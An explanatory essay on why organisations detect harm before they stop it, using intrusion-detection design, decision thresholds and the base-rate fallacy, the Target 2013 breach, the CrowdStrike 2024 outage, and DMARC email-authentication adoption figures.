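# Why Detection Outpaces Intervention in Technology Oversight

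## Detecting, intervening and the cost of a wrong stop

Technology oversight means noticing when a technical system does harm and changing what the system does. Companies do most of it themselves, through security teams, control rooms and moderation departments, with regulators and courts as a backstop. They oversee refineries, railways, advertising platforms, trading software and now AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and use tools with little human involvement.

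Organisations often learn that a system is doing harm well before they can stop it, and sometimes well before they want to. This delay may not always be a fault, because stopping a system has its own drawbacks and, where harm is rare, most alarms are false.

Detection means noticing that a system, a person or a message is doing harm or is about to, whether or not anyone acts on it. Intervention is any action that changes what happens, such as blocking a payment, pausing an account or shutting down a machine. Containment means limiting in advance what a system can reach or do, such as by keeping a computer off the network. A kill switch is a prepared way to quickly halt all or part of a running system. Containment works even against harm that nobody notices, while a kill switch is limited by the quality of detection because somebody has to notice a problem and decide to use it.

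### Why watching is cheaper than blocking

In computer security, an intrusion detection system looks for break-ins and raises an alarm, while an intrusion prevention system also tries to block them. The US standards agency NIST covers both in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). One product can often do either job, depending on where it is installed.

Most networks are easy to monitor. A switch, the device that passes traffic between the machines in a building, usually has a port that can provide a copy of everything going through it. If it does not, an engineer can fit a tap to the cable. A sensor that reads such a copy is passive. According to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, this is the more common arrangement, and it does not delay the traffic by adding a handling step. If a passive sensor crashes, the organisation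 temporarily cannot monitor its network, but its users notice nothing. A sensor that cannot keep up drops part of its copy and may miss an attack, but the real traffic still arrives.

An inline control can block activity because everything has to pass through it, so harmless messages wait for inspection along with harmful ones. An overloaded device slows the whole network or breaks connections. The owner of an inline control, unlike that of a passive monitor, also has to decide in advance what happens when the device fails. A control that fails open lets everything through, possibly at a moment an attacker has chosen, while one that fails closed blocks everything and causes an outage for everybody. The better choice depends on the network. ATO Pathways' *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) Security Requirements Guide* requires a device that aborts suddenly to enter a secure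 state with its access controls still in force, but a hospital with patient monitors on the same network might reasonably want its device to fail open.

Engineers have tried to use passive equipment to block attacks. A passive sensor can, for instance, send forged "reset" messages to both ends of a suspicious connection, so that each machine treats the connection as closed by the other. This often fails because the resets arrive too late. The sensor has to receive its copy of the traffic, analyse it, recognise the attack and send the resets across the network, while the attack is already on its way to the target.

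Careful installation widens the gap between detection and intervention further. A new sensor produces many false positives, harmless events that it flags as harmful, until someone tunes it to the network's normal activity. The usual advice is therefore to switch on a few sensors first, with blocking disabled. Many inline products have a simulation mode that only logs what the device would have blocked. An organisation that has bought a product to block threats thus begins by only detecting them. This is sensible, but nothing in the equipment forces the organisation to turn blocking on later.

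Much the same is true outside computer networks. A camera can monitor a road without affecting traffic, but a barrier needs power, maintenance and a plan for when it sticks, and it must not come down on an ambulance.

### What a stop needs besides a switch

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) sets out four requirements for a stop, and a device that can block meets only part of them. First, a person or a machine must have the technical means to halt something at a known point, fast enough and without doing worse damage. Second, somebody needs the authority to use those means, possibly over another party's objection. Third, there must be a trigger, which is an understanding of what evidence is enough. Fourth, a rule on standing must settle whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop.

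Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and the hazard is plainly visible and takes no expertise to recognise. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders walked past. A couple of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders what the buttons are for. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot establish that the campaign caused the faster response, since local news had also covered McCluskey's death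 widely, but they suggest that the problem in February was not mechanical.

An emergency stop can also do harm. It takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet, which is why escalators have a separate, gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. For years, Washington's transit authority preferred not to publicise its emergency buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. The officials' worry was legitimate, but in weighing frequent small injuries against a rare death, they apparently gave the death too little weight.

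Pilots do no better than commuters, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites. When an aircraft comes in too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, the rules require the crew to abandon the landing and circle for another attempt. Crews do so in about 3% of unstable approaches. They have the controls, the training, the legal authority and instruments that display the problem, so these four requirements look necessary but not sufficient for a stop, because somebody still has to decide to make it.

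In more complex systems, different people hold the separate pieces. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refinery employers to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The state divided that authority on purpose, but with AI agents the division is mostly accidental. The developer of the model, the company that deploys it and the firm whose servers run it can each halt part of the system, but according to Perez's analysis, none of them can halt all of it.

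Perez therefore dislikes the phrase "kill switch", because it makes stopping sound like a mechanical choice between on and off and obscures the questions of who should stop a system, when and on what evidence. His main example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or something similar, but leaves open who may order a halt and what would justify one. His objection is fair when applied to legislation, but the term is harmless when it refers only to the technical means prepared in advance, the first of the four requirements. In Perez's own study of AI incidents, the missing element was sometimes this technical means and sometimes the authority to use it.

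### When a stop pays

Suppose all four requirements are in place and an alarm goes off. To decide whether to act on it, let p be the probability that the flagged event is harmful. Let C be the cost of a wrong stop, which means acting against something harmless. In a process plant, where the wrong stop is an automatic shutdown, engineers call it a spurious trip. Let H be the harm that acting would avert if the event is harmful.

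Acting costs C whenever the event turns out harmless, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C. Holding back costs H whenever the event turns out harmful, so the expected cost of holding back is pH. Acting is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C / (C + H).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold, the probability of harm above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form for programs that sort cases into two classes. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the averted harm to the cost of a wrong stop. If that ratio is 40, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%.

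It can be rational to stop something that is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, plus the 2% it would have earned on the sale. Refusing a thief saves the amount of the purchase, plus another $20 because it may prevent the next fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 3.8%, even though more than 95% of such payments may be honest. For a $100 payment, the threshold is about 15%.

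Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, which people easily get wrong. A cost table circulated with a well-known set of German loan records assigned a cost to turning away a good customer but none to turning away a bad one, though the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake in oversight is to set H to the total harm of an incident instead of the harm that acting now would still avert, which may be much less.

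Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, which is the proportion of all events that are harmful, is one in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of the harmful events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Operators therefore receive about 1,000 false flags and about 10 real ones, so the probability p that a given flag is real is just under 1%.

If a wrong stop costs $500 and each harmful event does $20,000 of damage, the threshold is 500/20,500, or 2.4%. Since p is below that, blocking every flagged event loses money, even with a detector that misses almost nothing. The organisation could instead pay someone $20 per flag to review it and block only the harmful events, or it could pause each flagged event reversibly, at a cost of $50 for every harmless event it delays. The table shows the results, assuming that the reviewer is always right and that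 a pause prevents all damage until someone decides.

| Response to all 1,010 flags | Harm averted | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Block every flagged event | $198,000 | $500,000 | −$302,000 |
| Human review, all the harm still avertable | $198,000 | $20,200 | +$177,800 |
| Human review, a tenth of the harm still avertable | $19,800 | $20,200 | −$400 |
| Reversible pause | $198,000 | $50,000 | +$148,000 |
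| Reversible pause, then human review | $198,000 | $70,200 | +$127,800 |

Human review is the best value if the reviewer arrives in time. If nine tenths of the damage is done before anyone looks, the delay alone turns a gain of $177,800 on a million events into a loss of $400. The size of that drop matters more than the small loss, which a slightly cheaper reviewer would turn into a gain. A pause costs more than a prompt review and far less than a slow one. The threshold for a pause is 50/20,050, or about 0.25%, which a 1% flag clears easily. A pause still pays after adding the cost of a later review, which is usually needed because a pause that nobody resolves becomes a block.

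Cheap, reversible interventions deserve more attention than they tend to get in arguments about kill switches. An organisation whose only available response is a $500 stop will sensibly keep watching, even when the evidence would justify a $50 response. But someone has to build the cheaper response beforehand, and some activities do not allow one, such as a chemical reaction that cannot be paused halfway for review.

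A better detector would also help, mainly if it produced fewer false positives. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% leaves p at about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises p to 9%, and outright blocking then earns $148,000. Blocking breaks even at a false-positive rate of about 0.04%.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument for network security in his 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the thing being tested for is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick ones. Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day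 and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson's network was hypothetical, and he chose its numbers for plausibility, but the structure of the result does not depend on them. He expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records while the number of intruders may not grow as quickly. Two decades later, Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called on researchers to analyse false positives as closely as successful detections.

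Axelsson has thinner evidence for his conclusion about how people respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, so he borrowed from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. If security staff are similar, they will not carefully review all 1,010 flags to find the ten real ones, and the table's assumption that the reviewer is always right will not hold. Axelsson cites a similar point from 1948, in advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

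Waiting is the obvious compromise between acting on every alarm, which is ruinous, and ignoring every alarm, which makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies", under which the security team lets some time pass before it responds to a signal. Further evidence can then raise p, but H shrinks while the team waits. In the invented example, once only a tenth of the harm remains avertable, the threshold for an outright block is 500/2,500, or 20%, against 2.4% at the start. An organisation that waits for certainty may find that its evidence has improved eightfold but the threshold has risen just as much. Waiting does little damage where harm builds slowly, but where most of the harm happens in the first minutes, the organisation has to decide before the alarm, by setting up an automatic response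 or containment.

### Four explanations of the gap

An organisation that detects a problem but doesn't intervene may not be negligent, though outsiders usually conclude that it is. The arithmetic above suggests that it may have been right to hold back because the evidence was weak and a wrong stop would have done serious harm. If so, most flags of that kind should have been harmless, and organisations that acted on similar flags should have caused outages, injured people or wrongly blocked customers. This explanation cannot excuse an organisation that failed to act on flags it believed were mostly correct.

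A less charitable explanation is that the people who could act did not bear the harm. The threshold formula assumes that a single decision-maker bears both C and H. In practice, the organisation that orders a wrong stop usually bears its cost, in lost sales or angry users, while the harm may fall on customers, the public or another company. Suppose the organisation in the example bears all of C and only a tenth of H. Its private threshold is then 20%, compared with 2.4% when everyone's losses are counted, so it will let a great deal of harm continue while acting correctly by its own calculation. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as a lack of technical measures. If this explanation is right, fines, liability or an insurer's demands should close the gap without new technology, and the same organisation should be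 quick to stop whatever harms its own revenue.

The means to stop something may also be harder to build than the means to detect it. An inline control costs more than a tap on the cable, and parties who may have little reason to negotiate must agree on authority, triggers and standing. If this is the explanation, there should be organisations that had good evidence and every motive to act but still could not, or that needed years and a great deal of money first. New laws would help slowly, if at all, until the equipment was in place. This explanation is easy to confuse with bad incentives, because an organisation that does not care to stop something will rarely pay to build the means. Checking whether people used the controls once they existed, or left them in simulation mode, would separate the two.

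Finally, the gap may be smaller than it appears because the detection was never very good. After a disaster, investigators know what to look for in the logs, so they can find the one alert that mattered, even if it looked no different from a thousand others on the day. It is a stretch to call that alert "detected" when a program flagged something but no person noticed. Published cases also make detection look more reliable than it was, because official inquiries record ignored warnings that proved correct, while ignored false alarms leave no trace. Judging each case requires establishing who knew what at the time, how confident they were, and how many equally alarming signals they had already seen come to nothing.

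## Ignored alerts at Target in 2013 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

In late 2013, thieves copied about 40 million payment card records from the US retail chain Target. Target's security software raised alerts before the thieves began removing data, but staff decided not to act on them immediately. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending a faulty update to its security software. Taken alone, the Target breach is a reason to let security software act without waiting for people, while the CrowdStrike outage is a reason to give it less power over the machines it runs on.

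### What Target's staff saw

The most detailed chronology is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and outside analyses while Target was still investigating, so parts of it rest on unnamed sources. The attackers first stole login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They then reached the cash registers by a route that remains unclear and installed software that copied card details from each register's memory before the register sent them for payment. Another program moved the stolen data across Target's network and out through its firewall.

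| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They try out their software on a small number of registers |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software flags malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Most registers now carry the card-copying software. The attackers install the program that will send data out, and a FireEye detection system raises its first alerts |
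| 2–3 December | The attackers update that program twice, which sets off more FireEye alerts, and data begins to leave |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes the software from nearly all its US registers |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

FireEye's product looked for malicious software entering the network. Its alerts carried the generic label "malware.binary", which indicated that a program looked hostile but gave little information about what it did. According to *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, a Reuters story in The Philadelphia Inquirer that drew on reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek, Target's security team in Bangalore received the alerts on 30 November and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis. A Target spokeswoman said that staff had evaluated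 the activity and concluded that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Staff therefore looked at the alerts but misjudged them, so calling the alerts ignored is misleading if that means nobody looked.

The first FireEye alert came about two days before any data left the network, when almost all the harm could still have been prevented. Over the following two weeks, the attackers collected 11 gigabytes of data, including card records and the names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers. Deleting one program on 30 November would have slowed the attackers and might have led someone to ask how it had got there, but they would still have had access to the network and could have tried again.

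FireEye's product could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off, according to two people who audited the product's role after the breach and spoke to Bloomberg. Shane Shook and John Strand, two outside security specialists who had used FireEye's technology, said that the vast majority of its customers did the same because the function sometimes flagged harmless data as malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. They gave no count, so "vast majority" is an impression, but their reason is a common one for setting an inline control to detect only.

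### From an alert to an isolated machine

Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, described the work of the company's security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems and responds to attacks, in his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2014). Target's systems logged more than a billion events on an average day, and software narrowed these to a few hundred for staff to review. If "a few hundred" means 300, the software passed on roughly one event in three million. Staff then opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment.

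An analyst who receives an alert first decides whether it deserves more time, a step called triage. The analyst checks which machine raised it, what the suspicious file did and whether similar alerts have turned out to be harmless. If these checks raise concern, the analyst opens a case, and a more experienced investigator looks for related activity on other machines. When the threat appears real, the team isolates the affected machine. Its security software cuts every network connection except the one to the team's console, so that investigators can keep examining the machine. The team removes the malware and replaces stolen passwords later.

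Alerts pile up mainly at triage, because software produces them and people have to read them. Suppose a team receives 300 events a day and each takes fifteen minutes to review. That is 75 hours of work, enough for nine to ten analysts. If a new detector adds 30 events a day and the company hires nobody, the team will be a full day behind after ten days. To avoid this backlog, most teams will spend less time on each alert or skip those that look routine, such as one labelled "malware.binary".

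Work can also stall when the security team wants to isolate a machine. Disconnecting an employee's laptop inconveniences one person, but disconnecting a server may stop a warehouse or a payment system, so the team may need the consent of whoever runs it. Target seems never to have reached this stage, as its staff had judged the alerts earlier. Once the Justice Department convinced the company that something was wrong, it removed the malware from nearly every US register within three days, which suggests it had the means to intervene.

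Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows a long run of false or trivial alarms. It is a plausible explanation for Target's mistake, and Shook and Strand both favoured it because they believed the company probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. But neither had seen Target's records, and Mulligan's figure of a few hundred events a day covered all the company's tools, not just FireEye's. The Senate staff said only that employees could have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its analysts were tired, careless or made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong without knowing how many earlier FireEye alerts had been false.

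At 300 events a day, Target's staff would have seen about 3,600 between the first FireEye alert and the Justice Department's call, and only a handful concerned the program that sent out the data. Each of those was easy to dismiss on its own. But FireEye's and Symantec's products had both flagged the same server within days. In the previous section's invented example, a single flag had about a 1% chance of being real. If a second, equally good detector with unrelated errors flags the same event, the chance rises to about 91%. Real products share some errors, since both may flag the same unusual but legitimate tool, and the attackers had disguised their program as a real BMC Software product. Even so, an analyst who compared the two warnings would have had a much stronger reason to act than either gave alone.

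Incentives may have mattered too. Banks bore part of the loss because they had to cover fraud and replace cards, though they could then try to recover the money from Target. Sharing the loss this way would give a purely self-interested retailer less reason to intervene, but no public evidence shows that the analysts weighed such costs.

After the breach, Mulligan told the committee that Target was "asking hard questions" about its staff's judgements. The technical measures he listed depended less on those judgements. Target was dividing its network more strictly, so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach another, and requiring a second proof of identity from more users. It was also speeding up its rollout of "whitelisting", which allows only approved programs to run, on its registers. A working whitelist would block card-copying software even if analysts had dismissed every alert.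 These measures are mostly forms of containment, and they would have been useful in November 2013, two months after Target was certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standards.

### A faulty update at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor looks for attacks and blocks them. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor and, between versions, sends out small files called Rapid Response Content that list new patterns of behaviour to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released one of these files to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

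CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a fault, present since February, in a template for detecting attackers who abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template defined 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every pattern built on the template had a wildcard in the last position, which accepted any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing input. One of the patterns in the July file required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read it, it went past the end of its 20-item list into memory it should not have accessed and crashed, which also crashed Windows.

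Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's engineers had tested the template with wildcards in the last position, so their tests never triggered the fault. The tool that validated new files approved this one because it was also designed for 21 inputs. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the sensor, but only with the pattern files current at the time, so it could not cover a file CrowdStrike wrote months later. A check on the length of the list, which is routine in this kind of software, would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

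The outage was therefore caused by a failed update, not by Falcon mistakenly blocking a harmless program, so a lower false-positive rate would have made no difference. The threshold formula includes the harm from acting wrongly on an alarm, but not the risk of installing software that has the power to act, which a customer runs even if no alarm ever goes off. An organisation deciding whether to install a powerful inline control should count that risk separately.

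The July file was also meant to improve detection. A passive sensor on a network cable can crash without users noticing, but Falcon's detector runs alongside its blocker, with the same deep access to the machine. In products that combine the two, a failure in detection can disrupt the machine being monitored.

### Why security software runs so deep

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, hardware and all other programs. Ordinary applications run outside it, in user mode. When an application fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a serious fault in the kernel stops the whole computer.

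Security companies accept that risk because the kernel is the best place to block an attack from. Code there can detect every program that starts and every file that another program writes, and it can stop either. CrowdStrike also loads its kernel component early during startup, so that it is running before any malware that tries to start ahead of ordinary programs. The Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told Channel Dive that a kernel component can examine a new program and end it before it does anything, while security software in user mode has traditionally been notified only after the program started. A short-lived malicious program might have finished its work by then. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, added that software in user mode has no more privileges than the malware it is trying to stop, so the malware can try to switch it off.

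Early loading also made the recovery slow. Many of the affected computers restarted endlessly or dropped into recovery mode, where they could not receive a corrected file in the normal way. Each machine had to be started in "safe mode", a reduced version of Windows for repairs, so that the faulty file could be deleted, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Staff had to do this by hand unless an administrator could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike had been able to update millions of machines at once, but it could not repair them that way. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of its Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of the level in the week before the update.

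Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. But a disproportionate share belonged to large organisations that run critical services, and the crash disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Channel Dive put the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

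### What a staged rollout would have changed

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update first to a small group of machines, often its own, and waits to see whether anything goes wrong. If nothing does, it repeats the process with a larger group. CrowdStrike had not done this with the July file. It concluded in its analysis that it should have, and has since added successive "rings" of deployment with a period of monitoring after each.

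A staged rollout would have limited the damage, though it would not have found the bug in advance. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company would probably have noticed quickly, since a crashed sensor stops reporting. The outage would have been just as bad for the owners of those 85,000 machines, which is a good reason to start with a much smaller group that excludes hospitals.

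The drawback is that, with four rings and a six-hour wait between them, the last customers receive a new pattern 18 hours after the first. The delay hardly matters for a file that gathers data on techniques that might be new, like the one in July. But CrowdStrike had designed these files to respond quickly to new threats, and the delay matters a great deal when a pattern would block an attack already spreading from company to company. The wait should therefore be shorter for more urgent updates, though every update should still go through the first, smallest ring. CrowdStrike now also lets customers choose where and when they receive such files. Customers who choose to wait are less exposed to CrowdStrike's mistakes but more exposed to new attacks.

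### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft has since tried to make this kind of access less dangerous. It met security companies in September 2024 and launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative two months later. Partners in the programme must now release updates gradually. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), in July 2025 some of them would receive a private preview of a system that lets security products run in user mode.

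That system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, as announced in Microsoft's *What's next*. Windows handles the sensitive work inside the kernel and notifies the security product of activity involving files, programs and system settings. The product, running outside the kernel, can then have Windows block that activity. This partly answers Yosifovich's objection, raised before the release, that user-mode software is notified of a new program too late. Tang's concern about tampering is harder to settle from a product announcement. Criminals already use tools designed to disable security software, and only experience with the new products will show how well they resist such tools.

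The change has taken a long time even though everybody involved had a reason to make it. The first products were only starting to use the platform 28 months after the outage and 16 months after its private preview was due. Sophos and Bitdefender planned releases for the end of 2026, while CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and several others gave dates in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's Defender was due to reach preview in early 2027. Security companies had to review decades of code to work out which features relied on the kernel, and Microsoft had to find another way to provide each of them. This supports the explanation that the means of intervention are slow and expensive to build, since weak incentives can hardly explain a delay after such a costly and public failure.

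Some security software will still run in the kernel when the work is done. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have. If Falcon keeps a component in the kernel, a fault there could still crash a computer, although fewer functions might depend on that component.

Recovery has also improved, at least in principle. A feature called Quick Machine Recovery can detect widespread startup failures, then download and apply a fix from Microsoft without a technician visiting each machine. But on the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, which businesses use, it is off until an administrator turns it on, according to Microsoft's *Windows Resiliency Initiative*. Companies have legitimate reasons to want control over software that changes their machines automatically, and they had similar reasons for turning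 off FireEye's automatic deletion. A company that leaves Quick Machine Recovery off, though, will again have to repair machines by hand.

### Intrusions that nobody notices

Many organisations do not detect intruders until somebody tells them, although Target's case suggests that detection is the easy part. In 2013, the year of the Target breach, federal agents told more than 3,000 US companies that hackers had broken into their systems, according to a Washington Post figure quoted in Brookings' *Sharing threat intelligence*. A better way to isolate machines would not have helped a company that had no idea it had been hacked.

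More recent evidence comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers attacks investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of these attacks, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside party such as the police told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, slightly more often than victims found the attacks first.

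Mandiant's median time from intrusion to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Target took 30 days from the attackers' entry to the Justice Department's call, or 18 days if the first FireEye alert counts as discovery. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a tool for keeping secret access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days. Attackers install it on equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways, which usually cannot run security software like Falcon. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find BRICKSTORM, they may have no record of how the attackers got in.

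These figures cover only Mandiant's clients. Companies that stop an intrusion in its first hour are unlikely to hire outside investigators, and their absence makes discovery look slower than it is. Intrusions that nobody ever finds are also missing, which makes discovery look faster, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

A victim warned by an outsider may also have had alerts from its own systems. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department, twelve days after FireEye's first alert. Some of the 34% in Mandiant's data may have had similar alerts that nobody followed up, so the figure may combine failures to detect with failures to act. The objection is strongest for espionage through equipment that no security product monitors, where detection rather than response is the bottleneck.

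### Less time to respond

For other attacks, the time available for a response has shrunk. Often one criminal group breaks in and another uses the access to steal or lock up data. The median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as part of the break-in. The second group may still wait before using its access, but a security team can no longer count on having several hours before a minor infection becomes serious.

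Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. A routine alert may now be the start of a much more harmful attack, so the probability needed to justify a response is lower. The advice is sound, but a team that only marks more alerts as urgent will have just as many to review and will no longer be able to tell which ones matter most. Mandiant also recommends reducing the noise by giving employees a fixed set of approved tools, so that unfamiliar software stands out, and by examining related alerts together instead of one by one. Examining related alerts together could have helped Target's analysts. Automatically isolating an ordinary laptop is also reasonable, since a technician can reconnect it within minutes if the alarm was false, but most companies will want a person to decide before they isolate a payment server.

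Repairing known flaws faster would help less than it once did. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which accounted for 32% of Mandiant's cases. Software makers usually fix such flaws by releasing an update, called a patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw has fallen to minus seven days, so the first attack now comes, on average, a week before the patch. A mean can hide wide variation, and a company that leaves old flaws open for months is still taking a needless risk. But even a company that installed every patch on the day of its release would have been exposed to many of these attacks, and after the CrowdStrike outage few companies will want to install every update everywhere on its first day.

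A company has to rely on limits it set beforehand when an attack arrives before both the patch and the alarm. Ransomware groups now look for a victim's backups and delete them, so that the victim must either pay or rebuild its systems. Mandiant advises keeping backups in a separate environment with its own logins, and in a form that nobody can alter, so that an intruder who controls the main network cannot destroy them.

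## Email authentication: a setting to watch and a setting to block

FireEye's customers could turn off automatic deletion privately, so outsiders cannot count how many did. Email involves a similar choice that anyone can look up. The owner of a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, can publish a short record to ask other organisations' mail servers to report messages that forge the domain. The owner can change one word in that record to ask them to block those messages too.

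Engineers call this system DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance. It comes close to a natural experiment on the gap between detection and intervention, because both settings rely on the same checks and equipment. The comparison is imperfect because owners choose their own setting, and those that block may differ in other ways from those that only watch. But every owner with a working record has the option to block.

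### How a receiving server checks a message

The original design of email lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2025) describes what a participating server does with a message that has, for example, billing@example.com in that line. The draft became the current standard in May 2026.

1. The server reads the domain in the "From" line and looks up its DMARC record in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains.
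2. It runs a check called SPF (Sender Policy Framework). Each message has a second sender address, which most readers never see. The server looks up which machines may send mail for that address's domain and checks whether the message came from one of them.
3. It runs another check called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). If the message carries a digital signature, the server verifies it with a key that the signing domain has published. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts along the way.
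4. It tests alignment, which means that a domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the "From" line. Without this step, a forger could pass both checks using a domain of their own. Nearly all owners accept a "relaxed" match, which treats news.example.com and example.com as the same.
5. If either check passes and aligns, the message passes DMARC. If neither does, the server turns to the policy in the owner's record: "p=none" requests no action, "p=quarantine" asks the server to treat the message as spam, and "p=reject" asks it to refuse the message.

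If the record includes a reporting address, participating servers also send the owner a summary, usually daily, of who sent mail in the domain's name. By then any forged messages have already arrived. The owner can use the reports to warn customers or fix its own settings, but only the receiving server has the result of the check in time to block a message.

A DMARC policy is a request, which the receiving server may ignore. A spam filter may also catch a forged message under p=none. DMARC covers only forgeries of the exact domain, so a criminal who registers a lookalike such as examp1e.com can pass every check. Some forgers will switch to a lookalike, so blocking prevents less harm than the number of forged messages suggests.

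### How many domains block

*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that in January 2017 only 3.1% of the million most popular websites had DMARC records, and about three quarters of the valid records specified no action. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) looked at domains of all kinds, not just popular ones, and also found records for about 3%.

*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has the most detailed recent figures, based on daily checks of 100,000 popular domains from April to December 2025. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, by Samuel Chenard, reports on a scan of a similar group that his email authentication company, Palisade, ran in August 2026.

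| Study | Domains | Have a record | Of those, request no action | Quarantine or reject | Reject alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* | Top million, January 2017 | 3.1% | 76% | 24% | 14% |
| *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* | All kinds, 2022 | About 3% | 50% | 48% | 37% |
| Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000, April 2025 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 27% |
| Chenard | Top 99,300, August 2026 | 58% | 36% | 64% | – |

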